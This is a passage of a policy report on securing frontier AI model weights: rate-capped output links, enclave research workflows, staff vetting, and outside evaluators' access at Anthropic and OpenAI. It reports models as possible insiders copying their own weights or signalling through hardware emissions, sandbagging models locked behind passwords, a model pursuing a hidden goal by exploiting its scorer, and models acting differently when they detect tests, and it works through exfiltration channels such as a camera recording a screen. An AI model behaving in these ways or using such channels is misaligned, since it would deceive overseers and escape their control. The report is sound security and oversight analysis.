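Every answer from a model is data leaving the enclave, so a company can't block all outgoing data. The draft instead relies on the weights being so large that they would take a long time to send over a rate-limited link. Hardware on the outgoing link caps the number of bytes per second, and the cap holds even if an intruder takes over the software that monitors it.

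If the weights take up S bytes and the link carries r bytes per second, copying them takes at least S/r seconds. For a 2-terabyte model and a rate of 1 megabyte per second, that is

2,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. The rate is only an illustration, because the draft sets none. Each company would choose a rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

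Twenty-three days is long enough only if someone notices the theft in that time, and Snowden copied documents for about ten months. The table shows how low the cap would have to be for a theft of 2 terabytes to take ten months, and how many 2,000-character answers could still be sent under that cap.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Answers that fit through the link |
|---|---|---|
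| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 500 a second |
| 75 kilobytes per second | About ten months | 37 a second |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for researchers) | About 570 years | 200 an hour |

A popular product would probably need more than 500 answers a second, which would require several enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights and its own link. A thief who controlled ten of those links could send a tenth of the weights through each and finish in a little over two days. The company would have to account for all its enclaves when setting the cap, even though no network connects them.

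The task force acknowledges that the method also depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could copy out a 100-gigabyte model, about the estimated size of GPT-4o, in 28 hours. The thief might also shrink a larger model by storing each weight less precisely, but would first have to get a program past the signature check.

Companies can lower the cap if they send out less data. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or combining results inside the enclave and releasing only the total.

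### One experiment, from code to results

Nair, the interpretability researcher on the invented roster, wants to know whether the model's internal calculations look different when it gives an answer it has evidence against. With an interactive session on an ordinary server, she could look at some values, change a line of code and try again within minutes. At SL5 she would go through these steps:

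| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the Red Zone | Nair leaves her phone outside and goes through a pair of interlocking doors | She waits for an escort unless she has the highest personnel level |
| Bring in a public set of true and false statements | Software checks the data for hidden attacks in an isolated staging area | She waits for the check, and for a person to review anything it flags |
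| Write the code | She tries it on a less dangerous model outside the enclave | Little, but the protected model may behave differently |
| Submit the code | Reviewers test it and sign it | Probably the longest wait |
| Get permission to run it | Two people approve, including a top-level custodian | She waits until both are available |
| Run it in the enclave | The accelerators check the signature and run the program | If the code has a mistake, she corrects it and submits it again |
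| Get the results out | The data goes through the capped link | From less than a second to several weeks |

Suppose review takes one working day and approval takes two hours. If Nair needs five attempts to get the experiment right, she spends more than six working days waiting. The number of attempts matters more than either time, because a researcher who is exploring has to wait for each new idea instead of only once.

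The last delay depends on how much data Nair wants. If the model calculates 8,000 two-byte values in each of 100 layers for every piece of a word, that makes 1.6 megabytes per piece. Recording everything for 1,000 texts of 1,000 pieces each would produce 1.6 terabytes, which would take 18.5 days to transfer out at 1 megabyte per second. A guard at the exit would also have trouble telling such a transfer from a theft of the weights.

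Her program could instead calculate one score per layer for each text and discard the raw values. The scores would total about 400 kilobytes and leave in under half a second. But then she has to decide what to measure before seeing the data, and may miss a pattern she did not expect.

A company could save time by having reviewers sign a general research tool once and letting Nair change its settings. But the more the settings allow, the closer the tool comes to the interactive coding the draft bans. An intruder might also combine several harmless operations into one that extracts weights. The task force wants accelerators to block such combinations but has not established whether this is feasible for interpretability research.

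### Experiments run by AI

An AI agent can write experiments much faster than people can review them. If all its code had to go through Nair's review, the reviewers would either hold up the research or stop reading carefully. The draft avoids this by keeping most AI-run experiments out of the enclave. The protected model stays inside and sends its code through the capped link to confined machines in the larger network, which run the code with few privileges and hold no protected weights.

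This also keeps a model from running unreviewed code next to its own weights, where it could try to copy them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that companies should treat AI models as a new type of insider. She doubted that any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but thought strong containment would allow time to find something better. The SL5 draft standard even covers the possibility that a model might send radio signals by varying the electrical activity of its hardware. Partly for this reason, it requires metal enclosures around the enclave's servers that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

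Keeping experiments outside works well when an agent is testing a new method on a small model, but not when the experiment has to inspect or retrain the protected model. Code for those experiments still needs review and a signature, so the companies that use AI most heavily for research on their best models would have the longest review queues. They might be tempted to have a second AI model review the code, but the draft warns that attackers can write code to mislead an AI reviewer.

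### Five levels of trust

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and to the systems that guard them.

| Level | What the company requires in addition to the levels below |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Notice of travel, agreement to the two-person rule, and interviews with the employee and references |
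| 5 (weight custodians) | Special procedures for handling weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

Staff at every level fill out a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US clearance applicants. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. RAND recommended screening people with access to weights every six months. The draft's intervals are longer, but it adds continuous monitoring, which is most intensive at level 5. Warning signs can lead the company to suspend someone's access, which Teixeira's superiors failed to do.

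Two people have to approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them has to be at level 5. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

The escort rule could require many people at level 5, which would weaken the two-person rule. At least two authorized people must be in a Red Zone at all times. Only people at level 5 may enter without an escort, and they must continuously escort everyone else. The larger research network is also in Red Zones, so anyone who writes code on it has to work in one. If 300 researchers at lower levels are at work and each escort can watch six, the company needs 50 escorts at level 5 on every shift. By comparison, at a much lower security level, RAND would let only 20 people copy the weights.

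The escorts would not all need permission to copy the file, but each could act as the custodian in a two-person approval unless the company kept a separate list. It would be simpler to apply the escort rule only to rooms with enclave hardware and let researchers at level 4 work unescorted elsewhere. That would weaken the protection of the larger network but let the company keep far fewer people at level 5.

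### A company that certifies itself

A government security official decides whether to accredit a SCIF, but under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the rules. Either one works for the executives who want the data center to open on time, so the conflict of interest is worse than in a special access program, where the approver works for the government. The task force itself asks whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

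An outside inspector would need a standard to inspect against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that AI labs and data-center operators either treat their facilities like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, without a consistent basis for assessing them. The SL5 draft could become that basis, but some of its requirements are not yet specific enough for an inspector to judge easily. For example, the draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, room or only rack.

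### What a private employer cannot find out

Vetting is the weakest part of the comparison with classified compartments. A government investigator can check intelligence files and ask other agencies about a candidate's contacts, while a company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult. If a foreign intelligence service has planted an applicant, the evidence may exist only in classified files.

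Government vetters also make mistakes, as they did with Snowden, but a private company could not have checked the clearance database that held the warning about him.

State law restricts companies further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes a California law that applies when an employer has an outside firm investigate a job candidate's character. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, argued that companies should not have to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. A spy could learn from it what had aroused suspicion.

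The law is useful because these reports can be wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom two are foreign agents, and a check flags half of the agents and 5% of everyone else. It would flag one agent and about 50 honest people, who can't correct their reports if they can't see them. Limiting a flagged employee's access to weights during an investigation would do less harm than dismissal, and most AI research can continue without the ability to copy the weights.

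### Researchers who are not US citizens

SCI access normally requires US citizenship, a rule AI companies could not adopt without losing many of their best researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them have become citizens, so the rule would exclude a smaller share, but nobody has published figures for each company.

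The US government briefly imposed a similar rule in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The restriction applied to any use of the models, which made it much broader than a limit on who can access their weights. The department lifted it on June 30.

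Other industries have handled this problem for decades. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that employee's country. Companies therefore write plans that specify who may see what, and apply for a license for each person who needs more. License exceptions cover citizens of some partner countries but not Chinese citizens. An employee must stay off the controlled work while an application is pending.

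Some of these rules depend on a person's conduct as well as nationality. One provision on military technology allows certain transfers if the company checks for regular travel to particular countries, business ties there or continuing contact with their agents. Just Security favors this approach for AI companies. It would probably catch more than a citizenship rule, since Hall, Greenglass, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans. Those cases show that a company cannot rely on citizenship, though they do not prove that citizens are as risky as foreigners, because most people with access were citizens.

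### Private vetting

Companies could build their own vetting system and make it stricter as access becomes more dangerous. Thiergart supported this direction in 2025. She thought that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry, that the strictest government compartments reduced productivity too much, and that an all-citizen workforce was unrealistic. She proposed reusing government methods where possible and finding new ones where necessary.

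Private vetting can start immediately and cover every employee regardless of citizenship. Companies are also hiring people who know how foreign intelligence services work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers can train interviewers and recognize recruitment attempts, but they cannot bring CIA files to their new employer.

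Supporters disagree about how thoroughly to vet ordinary staff. The SL5 draft would require everyone to complete the long questionnaire, whereas Just Security proposes only checking most employees against government lists and confirming their immigration status. It would reserve the detailed questionnaire and continuous checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. The lighter system seems better for a company of thousands, because questioning employees such as salespeople would do little to protect the weights and would create a large file of private information that thieves could steal.

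Private vetting also matters less if one person can do little damage alone. The draft partly compensates for weak vetting with capped links, signed code and two-person approval. These measures work against an agent the company failed to identify, as long as the agent cannot persuade or deceive a custodian.

### A government partnership

The government could instead investigate people and tell the company whether to give them access, and it could keep the intelligence behind its recommendation secret. The SL5 draft also mentions classified contracts, information-sharing agreements and new legal powers as possible ways to arrange this. Just Security proposes that Congress override only the state procedures that interfere, and only for defined sensitive jobs.

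The federal government has already taken a step toward this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directed several agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include help with vetting, threat intelligence and data center security. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported in December that the NSA was working with AI companies and considered foreign intelligence services an active threat to them. The memorandum does not require companies to take part or agencies to vet the companies' staff.

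Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat lab security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights, explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies might invest too little on their own because a company bears only part of the harm if an enemy steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind competitors if it alone pays for strict security. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort.

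Under Nevo's plan, federal cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies would develop a screening process for people with sensitive access. Congress might have to create exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, sometimes with an insider's login. The government would also build highly secure data centers, starting with small ones that only run finished models.

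The full-scale centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Government ownership would provide the independent accreditation that the SL5 draft lacks. It would also give officials great power over a company's research, since they could decide who may enter the building.

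Nevo argues that preparing these tools does not in itself slow AI development, because companies need not use all of them until the danger justifies it. That is true of a screening process or a new chip feature. An empty data center is more expensive to keep in reserve, though Nevo would use the early ones for sensitive government work and, in an emergency, to hold a model that turned out to be dangerous.

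The usual complaint about clearances, that they take too long, is becoming somewhat weaker. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the Pentagon's background-check agency is using AI to make small decisions and pass the results to a person. Faster checks would answer part of Thiergart's objection, but they would not help a Chinese researcher whom the rules exclude.

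Government help may also come with conditions. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules for AI research on codes and encryption. The rules could require clearances and let the agency see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such work. RAND studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

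The case for government vetting is strongest for the few people who can copy weights or approve a copy. Only the government can check them against intelligence files, and checking 20 people would not take long. For researchers whose access already has technical limits, the extra information is less likely to justify the delay and the loss of foreign talent. Hughes, who carries the model to a new data center, would therefore need a government check. Nair would need only a private check if the link out of the enclave is slow enough.

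## Giving outside evaluators access to weights

If a company limits weight access to the people who build and run its model, it will exclude most of the people who might find something wrong with it. Independent auditors, government testers and university safety researchers don't help produce the model, and the company doesn't employ them or manage their security. A nationality rule would also exclude some of them. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models covered any foreign national, which on its face included testers at Britain's AI Security Institute.

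Governments have not agreed on how much access testers should get. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, compares the US and EU approaches. A June 2026 executive order lets companies volunteer a model for the US government to examine before anyone else, if the model meets a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models, or bring in independent experts to do it, under published legal powers. The EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. Whether that should include weights depends on what evaluators can do with them.

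### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator who can only query a model can measure its skill at dangerous tasks and try to trick it into breaking its rules. But the model may behave well in a test only because it detected the test. The evaluator also has to take the company's word for which model is answering.

Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that don't show up when evaluators only query a model. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They could often restore full performance without the password by fine-tuning the models on a few good sample answers. An evaluator can fine-tune a model in the same way to check whether it has a skill that it doesn't show when queried, or how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. The company can let evaluators do this through an interface that never reveals the weights.

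Evaluators who can run their own code on the machines that hold the weights can inspect and change the model's internal calculations. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Evaluators can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of guessing.

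Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared auditors with different access in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. The result favors deeper access, but the sample is very small, and the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the weights and how much from the data, which the successful teams also searched.

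Internal access does not always give evaluators better results. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to encode a secret and deny having it. In most of their tests, the best way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue from there, which requires no access to the weights.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Main limitation | Can the weights leak? |
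|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test abilities and safeguards | The cause of a good answer stays hidden | No, but distillation is possible |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Look for hidden abilities and fragile safeguards | Needs good sample answers or a way to score attempts | Not if the interface returns no weights |
| Own code beside the weights | Inspect and change internal calculations | Researchers can interpret only some of what they find | Yes, unless the company caps the output |
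| Own copy of the file | All of the above, without the company watching | The largest models need dozens of accelerators | Yes |

The access described in the last row helps evaluators more by giving them privacy from the company than by allowing new tests. That privacy has some value, since a company that watches an audit can prepare its reply, but it rarely justifies making a second copy of the weights.

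Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator could not learn about those procedures from a complete copy of the weights.

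### Secure reading rooms

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose letting auditors work with weights in rooms modeled on SCIFs. They were responding to the Mistral and Meta leaks, which RAND also cites. Mistral had reportedly given its full model to a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked within about a week after the company began slowly releasing it to researchers and partners.

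After such leaks, companies might only let outsiders query a model. Volkov and colleagues accept that this would prevent leaks but think a good audit requires more than queries. They acknowledge that neither leak came from an auditor. The leaks are therefore evidence against handing out copies, but they are little evidence of whether auditors can be trusted.

An auditor would leave her phone and other belongings at the entrance, pass armed guards and enter a room with soundproofing and radio shielding. Inside, she could work with the model however she liked. She could not bring in or take out paper or storage devices, and staff would regularly search the room for hidden equipment. The room closely resembles RAND's isolated room for employees, except that its users would not work for the developer.

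Such a room protects the weight file but not algorithmic insights. If the auditor notices an unusual feature of the architecture, she can still describe it to a competitor.

Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop that connects to the company's research system. It would have no USB port, printer connection or video output, and the company could lock it remotely after unusual activity. They describe the connection as limited to what a person can read and type, which is true only if no camera is pointed at the screen. If a program displayed data as a new pattern of half a million black and white squares 30 times a second, a camera could in principle record almost 1.9 megabytes per second. At that rate, it would take less than nine days to capture a file the size of Kimi K3. A room that excludes cameras avoids this problem, but a company that let auditors run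 their own code from a laptop would have to cap the data it sends to the screen.

The rooms have other drawbacks. Volkov and colleagues believe they could be cost-effective in cities and universities with many AI researchers, but defer the calculation. They also leave open whether working there would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. An auditor working ten times slower would finish only about a week's work in a ten-week assessment.

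A university could use one of these rooms to give academics access they rarely get now, but it would need the hardware to run the model. If the weights were in the room, every university that took part would be another place to steal them. If the room instead connected to the company's data center, only one site would have to guard the weights, though the connection would also need protection.

The proposal also leaves open how an auditor gets her results out. Someone has to check that her charts and notes contain no weights. If the company does the checking, it can read her findings early and object to them as security risks. An independent security officer could do it instead, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognize weights disguised as results.

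Reading rooms therefore make the most sense for the few audits that need unrestricted work on a model's internals. For other tests, an auditor can use RAND's servers with limited output and avoid most of the inconvenience.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

The arrangements that companies announced in late 2026 brought outsiders into the companies' offices. On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because it can't publish everything that matters for judging its safety work, as some of it would help malicious people or competitors. METR's staff see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

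The six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team can. Anthropic also gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

An assessment published on November 5 was an early test of these terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

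METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

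According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster. That concern is about algorithmic insights and similar know-how. Readers can't judge whether Anthropic redacted fairly, but they know where the gaps are. They would know much less if the company could also hide that it had redacted something.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

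In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies model behavior) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

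The four have different tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes with extracts from their terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access to models | Special limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
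| METR | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Answers from checkpoints, and records of the run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | Monitor training and find faults in it | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

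Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce staff member and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and can appeal the decision to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

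The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators is that harm can occur before a model is released. Transluce's full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, but the public will read only about released models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that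 the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Requiring approval for conversations makes some sense when the main thing to protect is what people know, and the Manhattan Project had similar rules for exchanges between sites. But an employee who wants to report that a safety test went badly may stay silent if OpenAI has to know about the conversation first.

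### Can any of them reach the weights?

METR's employee-like access at Anthropic doesn't imply that its staff can copy weights, because almost no Anthropic employees need to do that. A risk assessment team mostly needs to query models, read records and talk to people. Someone with this access could therefore pose less risk to the weights than a technician who replaces failed drives.

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. METR's terms refer to sampling checkpoints, which means getting answers from them, not the weights file. Goodfire's work comes closest to the weights because it analyzes model internals, and its software needs at least the values the model computes internally. This requires running code alongside the weights but not taking a copy of them.

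"Employee-like" access could mean the access of anyone from a salesperson to Marsh, who administers the machines on the invented roster. Companies could clarify the term by stating whether each evaluator can query a model, run code alongside the weights or copy the weights file. None of the announced tasks requires an evaluator to copy the weights out of the company.

End dates are clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Apollo's lasts four months. These limits resemble the expiry dates on the roster. Anthropic committed to ongoing access, which gives METR more time to follow up on its findings but requires someone to keep checking whether each person still needs access.

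METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early 2026 it also assessed models from Google and Meta. It therefore has to keep each company's secrets from the others. METR (2026) describes a system much like government compartments, with six confidentiality levels. Only researchers directly involved in a project learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

### More people to trust, or a company choosing its critics

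A security officer can object, with some basis, that every evaluator makes the access list longer and brings in an organization whose security the company doesn't control. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. The second attack could have been far more serious if METR had stored a company's weights on its own servers.

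At the 0.1% yearly rate assumed earlier, adding six evaluators to a list of 50 raises the chance of at least one thief from 4.9% to 5.4%. If copying takes two people, the chance of at least two thieves rises from 0.12% to 0.15%. But if foreign intelligence services find evaluators easier to recruit, and each evaluator has a 1% yearly chance of becoming a thief, the chance of at least one thief rises to 10.4%. Vetting the evaluators therefore matters more than their number. These figures assume that evaluators can copy the file, so any who can only query the model should not be counted.

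Critics of the companies worry more about who decides which evaluators get access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators who depend on an invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to.

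METR's November assessment is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which alarmed many people, and disclosed the extensive redactions. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left out both. But one candid assessment doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that could stop a profitable release, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement afterward.

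The two objections conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of access. Evaluators mostly want records, conversations with staff and access to early versions of models, none of which requires giving them a copy of the weights. A company therefore can't reasonably cite the risk of weight theft as a reason to withhold its safety tests. It has a stronger case for withholding training methods, because building security can't stop an evaluator from remembering them.

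### Read-ins for overseers

Classified programs also need overseers they don't choose. The Defense Department can't pick which legislators sit on the committees that oversee its special access programs. Even a waived program's list normally includes the ranking minority member of each committee, so at least one overseer usually belongs to the party opposing the committee's leadership. The companies' arrangements include no similar overseer.

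A company and an outside authority could share decisions about evaluators' access. A regulator or legislative committee would name the evaluators and decide what they need to examine, while the company could object to a person only for a stated security reason. An independent party would settle disputes. For example, the hypothetical roster might list an evaluator named Okafor, with permission to run code in the same environment as the weights until March 31 and a limit on the code's output. The company could not end her access early just because it disliked her findings.

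The EU comes closer to this than the United States, since its AI Office has legal powers and can appoint independent experts. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. They have some reason for caution, since a regulator can fine them for what it finds, but that power would also make it hard for them to ignore an unwelcome report.

Read-ins alone would not make oversight effective. Legislators who oversee secret programs still depend heavily on what the department tells them, as the A-12 program showed, and few of them could judge an interpretability experiment. Overseers of AI companies would need technical experts who can run their own tests, as METR and Apollo do.

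Official overseers would also need rules for telling the public what they found. Legislators usually can't reveal classified details, so voters have to trust their judgment. METR has the right to disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions, which helps readers judge those conclusions. An official overseer could have the same right without revealing any secret, and her unredacted report could go to the authority that appointed her. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it but is part of the organization that controls OpenAI.
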